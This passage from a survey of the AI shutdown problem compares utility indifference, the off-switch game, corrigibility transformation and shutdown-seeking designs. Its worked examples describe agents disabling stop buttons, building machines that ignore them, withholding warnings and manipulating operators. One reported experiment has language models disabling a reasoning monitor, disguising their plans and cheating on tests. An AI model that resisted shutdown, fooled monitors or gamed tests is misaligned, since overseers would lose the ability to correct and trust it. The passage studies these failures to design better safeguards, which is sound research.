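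Holtman reports a similar difficulty in simulations where the people in the agent's altered model attack the agent because their terminal doesn't work. He would object to calling the altered model a false belief, since the agent can have an accurate model of the real world and still plan with the altered one. That is a fair point about what the agent knows, but it doesn't improve the agent's bets.

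Arbital suggests that giving the actual world a probability of almost zero may make the agent go wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a version that relies on real events instead of imagined ones. They score the concert robot for serving a drink only when a person has checked the customer's age, which happens at random 1% of the time. The robot gains a point for serving an adult and loses one for serving a minor. Because it can't influence a customer's age, it gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. This method requires an event that the agent can't influence and, before it acts, can't tell apart from the one the designers care about. Such an event may be easy to find at a concert but much harder to find for an owner's decision to interrupt.

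Even a perfect version of the causal reply removes only the reasons for interfering that depend on the request. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which manipulating a person helps the agent with its task, but she may then fail to ask for a shutdown she wants. A causally indifferent agent manipulates her because it treats her request as already settled. Her average result is −0.25, no better than if the agent had shut down.

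## No reason to keep the request working

A compensation term ensures that the agent gains nothing from influencing the request as such. But the agent may still influence the request as a side effect of pursuing other goals.

An agent that gives requests no weight in its plans will disable the button for even the smallest gain in its task, and will give up nothing to keep it working. Soares and colleagues prove this about their own design in Theorem 6.

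### Machinery that ignores the stop command

They imagine an agent about to start a construction project. It is writing the software that will control the heavy machinery, and it can make the machines stop safely when someone presses the button. Doing so takes a little time and computing power.

Suppose the project is worth 10 if the machines obey the button and 10.01 if they ignore it. The designers foresaw that the machines might ignore the button, so they set the shutdown utility to 0 for a clean stop and −1,000,000 if someone presses the button and the machines keep going.

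Let v_S(a₁) be the shutdown utility the agent expects after first action a₁ if a request comes, just as v(a₁) is the task utility it expects if none comes. Let a* be the action of building machines that ignore the button and a# the action of building machines that obey it. Then

ε = v(a*) − v(a#) = 0.01

δ = v_S(a#) − v_S(a*) = 1,000,000

By Theorem 6, the agent prefers a* whenever ε and δ are both positive, no matter how small ε is or how large δ is. This is because the agent ranks its first actions by v alone (Theorem 4). Under v, a* is better by ε, and δ does not affect the ranking.

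| Machines | Task if no request | Shutdown utility if requested | Compensation | Total if requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the button | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ignore the button | 10.01 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,010.01 | 10.01 |

The compensation grows by 1,000,000 to cover the loss and by another 0.01 to match the better project. If the designers raised the penalty to a billion, the compensation would grow to cover that too. The likelihood of the request doesn't matter either. An agent that is 99.9% sure someone will press the button still builds machines that ignore it.

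With the compensation fixed at 10 for both designs, the agent would get −999,990 if a request came and the machines ignored it. It would then build obedient machines unless the chance of a request was below about one in a hundred million. Recalculating the compensation for every plan removes the agent's reason to wreck the kitchen, but also its reason to care whether stopping goes well.

When the request comes, the agent itself stops work, but the machines it built carry on. Arbital traces the fault to the minus sign in the formula and gives the general advice "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". It also describes a dilemma for agents that make a series of choices. If the agent ignores future recalculations, it will disapprove of the compensation its later self uses. If it takes them into account, anything that spoils a later shutdown also raises the later compensation,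 so an agent that can rewrite its own code has no reason to keep its shutdown routine.

Soares and colleagues see a conflict here between their requirement about building other agents and their requirement that the agent otherwise maximise task utility. A strict maximiser would build the machines that ignore the button. They mention that another version of indifference, by Armstrong, avoids this failure but still leads the agent to take bad gambles.

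They also expected this problem to be harder to fix than the agent's tendency to manage the news. In one respect they were too pessimistic, because causal indifference doesn't cancel the shutdown utility. Obedient machines score 10 + 0 = 10, while the others score 10.01 − 1,000,000, so the agent builds the obedient ones. Carey and Everitt count this as an improvement on utility indifference, although both designs fail in their example of the manipulated person.

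Holtman claims that his agents meet all five requirements and a sixth of his own. He also says that his later paper describes an agent that provably meets them all but is still less corrigible than one would like.

### How a request can fail without anyone opposing it

Suppose the tea robot's stop button draws a little current, and saving electricity counts toward the robot's goal. Turning off the button's circuit raises the value of its task from 10 to 10.01, so the robot turns it off. Disabling the button is a side effect of saving electricity, and the robot would have done the same if the circuit had powered a doorbell.

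A reader's comment on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* suggests that, with good enough tools for inspecting an AI's reasoning, one could recognise such a case by checking whether the AI counted a lower chance of shutdown as a pro, a con or a neutral side effect. The reader compares the side-effect case to a revolutionary who only wants to overthrow an unjust hierarchy and ends up in power. The owner can't stop the robot whether it disabled the button deliberately or as a side effect, but the two problems need different fixes. If the designers add a penalty of 0.02 for turning off the circuit, a robot that only wanted to save electricity will leave it on, but one that wanted to disable the button would look for another way to do it.

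A button can also break by itself. Soares and colleagues say that a corrigible agent should tend to repair safety measures when they break, or at least tell its programmers. Suppose the robot notices a loose wire behind its button. Fixing it would take 0.05 from the task and mentioning it would take 0.001, so the robot does neither. It has neglected its duty without touching the button, so a lock or an alarm around the button would not have helped.

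The robot also has no reason to share information that would lead its owner to stop it. Suppose it sees a tea towel too close to the flame, and its owner would certainly ask it to stop if she knew. If telling her would take even a second away from making the tea, the robot says nothing, which is also a neglected duty. If it is already talking to her and could mention the towel at no loss to its task, speaking and keeping quiet are worth the same, so the choice depends on chance or an accident of how the designers wrote the program. The designers could add a rule that breaks ties in favour of telling her. This is worth doing, but it doesn't help if silence improves the tea by even a thousandth of a unit.

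Helpers that don't obey can come about in two of these ways. On the construction site they are a side effect, because the obedient software takes longer to write. If the agent could download either of two equally good programs, only one of which obeys the button, it would pick one by chance. Carey points out that an agent choosing whether to go around its button is in much the same position as one choosing whether to remove the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown. An agent that would go around the button for a trivial gain would also remove those parts for a trivial gain.

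Helpers may be the most serious of these cases. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* warns that an agent which only pursued its task until someone pressed the button might create child agents that resist shutdown. If an agent that is indifferent to being stopped gives a helper only the task utility, with no compensation term, the helper has an incentive to prevent requests to stop.

Each of these accidents may be unlikely, but a long task gives them many chances to happen. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 small decisions, each with an independent 1% chance that the slightly better option damages some part of the route from the owner to the off switch. The chance that the route stays intact is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

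*Defining corrigible and useful goals* gives an extreme example of the value of corrigibility, in which people stop a paperclip maximiser partway through a takeover by saying "please stop". An agent with a compensation term would also stop if it heard them. But it might already have taken over the telephone network for its copper, so the request might not reach it.

### When indifference is enough

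Carey and Everitt state what people would need in addition to indifference. They call a person vigilant if she asks for shutdown whenever she should expect it to be better for her:

if E[U | what she knows] < E[U if it shuts down | what she knows], she asks it to stop

U is her own utility, not the agent's, and she must base her expectations on what the agent will actually do. She may ask it to stop more often than she needs to. An agent is shutdown instructable if it is obedient, ensures that she is vigilant, and is cautious, meaning that her expected utility if it shuts down is at least 0, which is treated as neutral. An agent counts as shut down only if its helpers stop too, so the agent on the construction site would not be obedient.

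They prove that, on average, such an agent never leaves the person worse off than neutral. Whatever she knows, either letting the agent continue is at least as good for her as stopping it, or she asks and it stops. She therefore does at least as well as if it had always shut down, which caution implies is worth 0 or more to her.

Carey and Everitt say that a cautious agent which ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information, but their definition seems to allow some withholding. Suppose a cup of tea is worth 5 to the owner, but on one morning in five an accident will lose her 10 unless she stops the robot. If she can see the kitchen, she stops the robot only on the bad mornings and averages 0.8 × 5 = 4. If the robot keeps the door shut, she can't tell which mornings are bad, and letting it continue is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. This is better than the 0 she would get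 by stopping it, so she counts as vigilant even if she never asks it to stop. The robot has lost her 2 units by withholding information, and it is still shutdown instructable. If the accident lost her 30 instead, continuing would be worth −2, and a vigilant owner would have to stop the robot whenever the door was shut.

The definition is strict in other ways. The reason given is that if there is any chance the human fails to ask the agent to stop when she should, there is a utility function for her under which the agent's behaviour causes her an arbitrarily large loss.

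Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference is sufficient under four conditions, but only for a weaker result. The agent obeys every request that really arises, but it might not obey one that someone forced into a situation where it would never have come up. The proof also needs a large penalty, k, for carrying on after a request. For every disobedient plan, k must exceed twice the largest task value divided by the chance that the plan leads to disobedience. If the task is worth at most 10, k must be above 2,000 for a plan that disobeys once in a hundred runs, and above 20 million for one that disobeys once in a million.

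Designers can do something about each condition without changing the agent's goals, but some are much easier to secure than others.

| Condition | What designers can do from outside | Where this stops working |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" and "continue" are always both possible | Send each signal at random now and then | The agent can cut the line |
| Shutting down never does harm | Keep a person or a second machine ready to take over | The agent makes itself indispensable |
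| The best plans for the task leave the agent able to shut down | Fit a mains switch that the agent can't reach | The agent has helpers or copies elsewhere |
| The best plans for the task leave the person vigilant | Add cameras, inspectors and independent advisers | The agent affects what they all see |

The first condition is mostly engineering. The second depends on the job. A tea robot is easy to replace, but Carey and Everitt point out that switching off a system in charge of an electricity network is dangerous. Holtman thinks the third is often easy to meet for limited agents such as self-driving cars. A car's designers can fit an emergency off switch and make sure that nothing the car controls can damage it or keep people from using it. He says this becomes hard when an agent can build or take control of new machinery, and that any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection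 can do so.

Vigilance is the hardest to secure from outside, because it depends on what the owner values as well as on what she can see. She could adopt a rule of stopping the robot whenever she is in doubt. Suppose she stops it 99 times in 100 when the kitchen door is shut, whatever the tea is like. This protects her, but it doesn't lead the robot to leave the door open. The robot plans as if no request will come, so if shutting the door improves the tea from 10 to 10.1, it shuts the door every time and she gets her tea only one morning in a hundred.

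### The manipulated operator

Carey and Everitt's counterexample violates only the condition about vigilance. A person wants an AI system to keep running half the time and to shut down the other half. She asks for shutdown exactly when she wants it, unless the system manipulates her first, in which case she may fail to ask even though she wants it to stop.

The system gets a reward of 1 for running and a bonus, γ (gamma), for manipulating her. The bonus represents how useful the manipulation is for the task. With a compensation term, the system compares the rewards it would get if no request came. Manipulating her is worth 1 + γ and leaving her alone is worth 1, so it manipulates her whenever γ is above zero, and afterwards does exactly what she asks.

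In a quarter of all cases, she wants the system to stop, doesn't ask, and loses 4. Carey and Everitt report that she averages −0.25. The formulas printed with the example don't produce that figure, but it follows if she gains 1.5 when the system runs as she wishes: 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25. With that gain, she would have averaged 0.75 if the system had left her alone.

A tie-breaking rule would not help, because the system has a definite preference. A larger penalty for disobedience would not help either, because the system never disobeys. Designers could remove the bonus if they knew about it, but they would then have to find every other way misleading the operator is useful, the same problem that made a list of penalties fail.

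### The price of upkeep

One could reply that the agent neglects the button only because its designers gave it no reason to keep the button working. They could add that reason to its goal, but they would have to put it in the task utility, because the compensation term would cancel anything they added to the shutdown utility.

Suppose the construction agent gets a bonus, w, for making sure that it and all its machines would obey a request to stop. With w = 1, obedient machines are worth 11 and the others are still worth 10.01, so the agent builds the obedient ones. It gets the bonus whether or not anyone presses the button, so it remains indifferent to the request itself, and to that extent the reply works.

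Someone then has to decide how large w should be, and Soares and colleagues ask how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour. With w = 0.005, the bonus is too small to change the agent's choice, because 10.005 is less than 10.01. With w = 1, the agent gives up the button whenever doing so is worth more than 1 to the project. If the project grows to be worth 1,000, the agent will give up the button for a 1% saving, which is then worth 10. A bonus fixed in advance becomes too small as the task's value rises, and so does a fixed value for stopping.

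A sensible value for w would reflect the chance that people need the button and the harm they would suffer without it. If the chance is one in a thousand and the harm is 1,000,000, w should be about 1,000. But the agent gives requests no weight, so the designers have to make this estimate for it, even though they wanted a button because they did not trust their own scoring.

They might prefer to err on the high side. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the button has a hidden fault. Each check takes 0.1 from the task and, by finding and fixing faults, divides the remaining chance of a fault by ten.

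| Value of a working button | Gain from first check | Gain from second check | Checks made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | No end |

Valuing the button very highly does little damage here because the checks are so good that the agent needs only five, which take 0.5 from the task's value. If each check removed only a hundredth of the remaining doubt, an agent that valued the button at 1,000,000 would find nearly 700 checks worthwhile, and 100 would use up the full value of a task worth 10.

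Soares and colleagues reject giving unlimited weight to preserving shutdown behaviour, because an agent told to preserve it "at all costs" might use valuable resources to verify repeatedly that it could shut down if asked. No number of checks brings the chance of a fault to zero, so the agent would always value another check more than the task.

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm makes obedience, vigilance and caution hard limits and has the agent do its task as well as it can within them, so designers don't have to decide how much each is worth relative to the task. They prove that this produces a shutdown instructable agent if any plan meets the limits. But the vigilance limit requires certainty, which few real plans could offer. The agent would also need to know the person's true utility function to apply the limits directly. Carey and Everitt concede that designers who had that function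 could simply tell the agent to maximise it, and would have much less use for a way to stop it.

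## Proposals that give up equal valuation

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that tries to maximise a person's true utility function without knowing what it is. The value the agent places on being stopped depends on what it learns about the person from her request to stop, so its designers don't have to set that value, whether equal to the value of finishing or not.

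### The request as evidence

In the game, a robot has a plan that is worth U to a person, while stopping is worth 0 to her. The robot wants what is best for her but doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Stuart Russell's. An AI assistant called Rob could book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and in those cases the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

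The extra 8 comes from the 40% of cases in which the booking would have lost Alice an average of 20. Rob would lose that 8 if it kept her from refusing, and it would get 0 instead of 18 if it lied about the hotel to make her refuse.

All this depends on Alice refusing for a reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a person switching the robot off with a bolt of lightning doing so. If something random stopped Rob 40% of the time, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Rob would book at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person switches the robot off exactly when its plan is bad for her, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the plan being good for her and some to it being bad. Good news about the task doesn't change this as long as some chance of harm remains, but if the value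 of stopping is fixed to equal that of finishing, the same news can make finishing worth more.

### When the agent would rather not ask

Suppose Rob is more confident and thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob still asks but now gains only 0.5 from it.

Neth then supposes that Rob might mishear the answer. If Rob confuses "yes" and "no" with some probability, it will cancel some good bookings and make some bad ones. The arithmetic is the same if Alice gives the wrong answer with the same probability.

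| Chance of a wrong answer | Unsure Rob: value of asking (booking at once: 10) | Confident Rob: value of asking (booking at once: 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 40.5 |
| 1% | 17.74 | 40.09 |
| 2% | 17.48 | 39.68 |
| 10% | 15.4 | 36.4 |
| 35% | 8.9 | 26.15 |

The unsure Rob keeps asking until nearly 31% of answers are wrong, but the confident Rob stops asking at about 1.2%. An agent that is certain of U has nothing to learn from asking, so it will accept no errors. If it is sure that its plan is worth 10 and thinks she will wrongly stop it one time in twenty, waiting for her answer is worth 9.5, so it goes ahead without her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when the human makes mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about her utility.

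Sometimes the agent is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a car that wrongly judges its adult passenger to be as unreliable as a toddler would reason the same way.

They also model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. She lets a plan worth U go ahead with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, she wrongly stops a plan worth 10 about 27% of the time, but a plan worth 50 only 0.7% of the time. Such errors give the robot less reason to avoid asking her than errors that are equally likely whatever the stakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of belief and error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

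Even a person who never errs may know less than the agent. *Corrigibility Transformation* cites Garber and colleagues (2024) to show that when information is partial, a request to stop doesn't always mean that stopping is best. Suppose the tea robot's owner sees a plume from the stove and can't tell whether it is steam or smoke, which are equally likely. Carrying on is worth 10 to her if it is steam and −30 if it is smoke, an average of −10. Stopping is worth 0, so she sensibly asks the robot to stop. The robot has exactly her goals but can see that the plume is steam, so it expects 10 from ignoring her and 0 from obeying.

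In this case she is better off with a robot that relies on what it sees. A robot that stops only for smoke gets her 5 on average, while one that always obeys her gets her 0. But from where she is standing, she can't tell the first robot from one that has mistaken smoke for steam. The conflict would disappear if the robot could explain what it saw and she had good reason to believe the explanation.

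Asking is a way to get information, and I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never leaves a decision-maker worse off in expectation. Neth points out that the proof applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may turn down information because it could be misleading. An agent that suspects its own updating will sometimes fail may also turn it down, and realistic agents have reason to suspect this because exact updating takes an impractical amount of computation. Some ways of making an agent more cautious could therefore make it less willing to ask.

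The proposal also assumes that the agent already wants what is best for the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* calls getting an agent to want this a difficult open problem. Even if the agent does want this, asking the person might change their answer. Neth mentions the worry that Rob could alter Alice's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. She would then have less reason to refuse, though she would still be free to.

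### Minding about defiance

Thorstad draws on the off-switch game in his reply to Thornley's argument that agents with a preference about being stopped will interfere with the button. He adds an earlier stage to Thornley's model, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The agent then decides whether to press the button, leave it alone or keep anyone from pressing it. Thorstad argues that a request gives the agent two reasons to comply, because it is a warning and ignoring it would be defiance.

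The prospect of a warning can also restrain an agent before anyone has asked it to stop. Suppose the agent sees a 1% chance that carrying on will lead to a disaster worth −1,000, and otherwise expects to get 20. Carrying on is worth 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 9.8, compared with 0 for stopping. People ask it to stop in 90% of the cases that would end in disaster and in 5% of the others. If they ask, the agent's estimate of the chance of disaster rises to about 15% and carrying on is worth about −137, so the agent stops.

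Suppose the agent can decide in advance whether to make the request impossible. Its expected value is 9.8 if it does and 0.99 × 0.95 × 20 − 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 17.81 if it doesn't, because people will usually warn it of a disaster. It therefore leaves them free to ask. As in the off-switch game, this result can fail if the agent is overconfident. If it thought the chance of disaster was one in 100,000, it would still expect about 19.8 from carrying on after a request. It would ignore the request if it could, and if it couldn't, it would have a reason to prevent it.

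Making an agent dislike defiance has a different effect. Suppose an agent sees no risk of disaster, gets 20 for carrying on and 0 for stopping, and loses 30 if it defies a request to stop. After a request, carrying on is worth −10, so it stops. If people make a request 5% of the time, leaving them free to ask is worth 0.95 × 20 = 19. Preventing requests is worth 20, because the agent can then always carry on without defying anyone. The dislike of defiance therefore gives the agent no reason to leave people free to make requests, and a small reason to interfere.

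Thorstad's model doesn't include the choice to prevent the request, because the agent acts only after the person has asked or kept quiet. If an agent could prevent the request, his argument would apply only if the agent expects to learn something from the request, or if its concern for people's wishes goes beyond disliking disobedience.

He mainly argues that people who predict an agent will cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning need to argue for that prediction, because he thinks such an agent is very different from one that sometimes does what people don't want. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, offers an argument for agents that regard their goals as settled. An agent that cares about everyone's welfare won't want to harm people, but it may still manipulate the few who can override it. If a hundred people control the off switch of a system that serves a million, manipulating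 them harms only one person in 10,000. This argument assumes that welfare simply adds up across people and that the agent doesn't expect oversight to correct its mistakes. Clark acknowledges that an agent that did expect this would have a much stronger reason to preserve the override.

### Rewarding the agent's answer

Rubi Hudson's method in *Corrigibility Transformation* doesn't require the agent to share people's goals. It makes the agent's answers to a request equally good, rather than the outcomes of stopping and finishing, and then tips the balance slightly towards "yes". The method covers any update to the agent's goal that arrives through an approved channel, with shutdown as one example. It has three steps:

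1. **Make refusal free.** Each action comes with a choice to accept or refuse any request that arrives while the agent carries it out. An agent that wants to keep going can just refuse, so it has no reason to give anything up to prevent the request.
2. **Score every action as if the agent refused.** An action's score is the long-run value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused all requests. The agent gets this score even if it accepts, so the two answers are worth the same.
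3. **Add a small bonus for accepting.** This breaks the tie.

The agent cares only about the score for its current action, which it receives after choosing the action and before carrying it out, so it gains nothing by surviving to collect later scores.

In the running example, preventing the request lowers its probability from 0.5 to 0.1 and the task's value from 10 to 9. If stopping is worth 0 under the original goal and the bonus is 0.5, the choices compare as follows:

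| Choice | Value under the original goal | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the request alone, refuse if asked | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the request alone, accept if asked | 5 | 10.5 |
| Prevent the request, refuse if asked | 9 | 9 |
| Prevent the request, accept if asked | 8.1 | 9.5 |

The agent does not try to influence whether it is asked to stop, and it stops if asked. It gets the bonus for being willing to stop, whether or not anyone asks, so it has no reason to provoke a request. Simply making stopping more valuable would give it a reason to do so. The transformation also seems to remove the incentive to arrange for a request to follow bad luck. An arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails doesn't raise the score, because the score counts the tails cases as if the agent had refused and carried on. Here the method resembles the causal reply, which treats the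 request as set from outside.

Hudson warns in a footnote that the transformation doesn't discourage an agent from preventing a shutdown when doing so takes no effort. If two routes to the kettle are equally short and only one passes the owner's chair, both score 10.5. Hudson advises setting up the channel for requests so that disrupting it always takes at least a little effort. That may be possible for a data connection, but it is harder for an owner's line of sight. Hudson also concedes that an agent may prevent a shutdown as a side effect. If closing the kitchen door raises the tea's value to 10.1, the robot closes it for a score of 10.6.

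An extension of the proposal lets the agent refuse requests on behalf of its helpers too. If the agent creates another agent that isn't corrigible, it receives a penalty larger than anything it could gain on the task. This would remove the incentive to build machinery that ignores the button, but designers would have to know which actions create such agents. Hudson leaves a general definition of those actions to others and suggests that, for now, the penalty should cover training neural networks on goals that aren't corrigible.

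### The gridworlds and the monitor

Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves from square to square. In the first, the agent had to cross two tiles to reach a target, and each tile had a 90% chance of shutting it down. Only one tile belonged to the approved channel. Each tile had its own button that disabled it, and the agent could also refuse a shutdown from the approved tile. The agent was meant to disable only the unapproved tile and accept a shutdown from the approved one.

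The experiment compared five ways of training the agent, with 64 runs of each. Reaching the target earned 32 points. Two groups also got a reward for accepting a shutdown, of 2 points in one and 128 in the other. These are the results with both tiles working:

| Training | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Disabled the approved tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% |
| Small reward for shutdown | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% |
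| Large reward for shutdown | 9.4% | 75.0% | 10.9% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Transformation | 89.1% | 0% | 3.1% |

Most of the agents that couldn't refuse a shutdown request learned to prevent the request, much like the tea robot with the kitchen door. The large reward should have had the opposite effect and led agents to seek the signal. An agent that crossed the approved tile without getting a signal could have earned more by stepping back onto it until one came, but none learned to do this. This is only weak evidence that large rewards are safe, because these agents refused most of the shutdowns that would have earned them 128 points, so they had evidently not learned what the reward was for.

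In the second gridworld, the agent earned a point for every fruit it picked. If it picked an unripe fruit that was under supervision, it usually received an update that, if accepted, made it pick only ripe fruit. Agents with standard training or a 1-point reward refused nearly all updates. Agents that couldn't refuse avoided supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, 96.4% of agents with a 64-point reward accepted an update, compared with 97.7% of agents with the transformation. Where fruit was scarce, the figures were 74.4% and 95.0%.

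The paper contradicts itself about whether the agents with the large reward tried to provoke updates. The main text says they often ignored a ripe fruit next to them and went looking for supervised fruit, but the appendix says they didn't do this. In the sparse environment they picked fewer ripe fruits than the transformed agents (0.90 against 1.31), which fits the main text. But they also picked fewer supervised fruits (0.82 against 1.06), which doesn't fit the claim that they went looking for them.

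The last experiment gave three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, 64 programming problems each. The models had instructions to cheat on the tests, which was the only way to pass. A monitor read each model's reasoning and would shut the model down before its code ran if it detected a plan to cheat. When the prompt explained how to disable the monitor and gave the goal of passing without being caught, the models disabled it 73.4% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1.0%.

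But that prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". So the drop mainly shows that the models followed an explicit instruction, as they often do in other shutdown tests. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from 17.3% to 0.1%, but the new prompt left out the goal of not getting caught. Hudson suggests applying the transformation in training, which would be a better test. The models still cheated in 92.2% of cases, so accepting oversight didn't make them work honestly.

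### Making shutdown the goal

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) drop the requirement that an agent have no incentive to cause its own shutdown. They would make shutdown an AI's only final goal and put up barriers to it, which people would remove once the AI had done useful work. They argue that shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing. An agent also can't keep pursuing shutdown after reaching it, whereas an agent told to make a thousand paperclips might keep recounting them to be sure.

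The barriers would also act as tripwires. If designers fear that an AI will learn to hack, they can lock its shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. An AI that learned to hack would then open the safe and shut itself down instead of using the skill against others.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing a useful task when it can't get itself shut down. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments), with the shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry the designers should let the AI escape it and reach the button. For example, the designers could publish a website that shuts the AI down the first time anyone visits it, so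 that an AI with free access to the internet would go there at once.

An AI that wants to be shut down might do harm to make people shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson think this danger is less serious than Soares and colleagues suggest. They point out that if people notice the AI trying to overpower them, they can let it shut down. This would end the conflict, but an AI that expected people to give in would have a reason to threaten them.

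Conitzer would make sure that the AI always has an easier way out. An AI that can manipulate people must be good at understanding how they think, so designers could include puzzles that test this skill and open the inner sandbox when solved. Suppose an AI has a 70% chance of frightening its owner into stopping it. If it has an 80% chance of solving the puzzle, it tries the puzzle first. If the puzzle is harder and its chance is only 50%, it may frighten her instead. In Conitzer's terms, the inner sandbox is then too strong. The designers would have to make the exit easier than every harmful way of causing a shutdown, including ones they haven't thought of. Lists of penalties have the same difficulty, although here the AI would be trying to find the exits its designers had left for it.

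*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) objects that an agent that seeks shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of working. The barriers are meant to prevent this, but the AI might spend its time trying to get past them. Conitzer expects that designers can make it give up after a short attempt. He also worries that people could come to depend on an AI that finds a way out after years of service, so he recommends puzzles that an AI solves either immediately or never.

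He sketches a proof that people following this plan would never create a dangerous AI. It needs four assumptions:

- For every dangerous set of abilities, some weaker set is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- People will build and test an AI between those two levels before they build a dangerous one.
- That AI will escape and press the button immediately.
- People will then stop building stronger AIs.

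Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong. The fourth may be the hardest to guarantee, since a company whose AI keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

### Strictly ranked goals

Designers could also rank the agent's goals so that it never trades a higher one for a lower one. Aran Nayebi has proposed a ranking that puts deference to people first, then keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, limiting side effects and, last, doing the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for values that can't be traded off. "Non-Archimedean" means that no quantity of a lower value can outweigh even the smallest quantity of a higher one. In the paper's model of the shutdown problem, blocking a shutdown that the person wants must always be worse for the robot than some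 other option.

Ranking a usable off switch above the task resolves the case of the construction machinery. Machines that ignore the stop button make the project slightly more valuable, but the agent rejects them because it compares usable off switches before it considers the project's value. However, if the higher goal is to make the switch as likely as possible to work, the agent will neglect the task, because it can always check the switch again. Giving the switch a large finite weight instead would end the checking, but only by letting the agent trade some of the switch's reliability for progress on the task.

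Designers could avoid both problems by asking only whether the agent itself has tampered with the switch. But then the agent wouldn't mend a loose wire. It is also unclear whether a robot that shuts the kitchen door has broken any of the higher rules, since it hasn't lied or touched the switch.

### No preference between early and late

Thornley gives up completeness, the premise that an agent's preferences have no gaps. He would train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, so that an agent wants to do as well as it can in the time it has, without preferring to be stopped early or late. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in gridworlds and to choose at random between shorter and longer runs. Thorstad objects that choosing at random can reduce performance without limit. If a short run yields 1 coin and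 a long one yields 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5, while an ordinary agent takes the long run and gets 100. Some of this loss is intended, since an agent in these gridworlds lengthens its run by pressing a button that delays its shutdown. The objection is stronger when nobody has asked the agent to stop and it could keep itself running by ordinary care, such as charging its battery.
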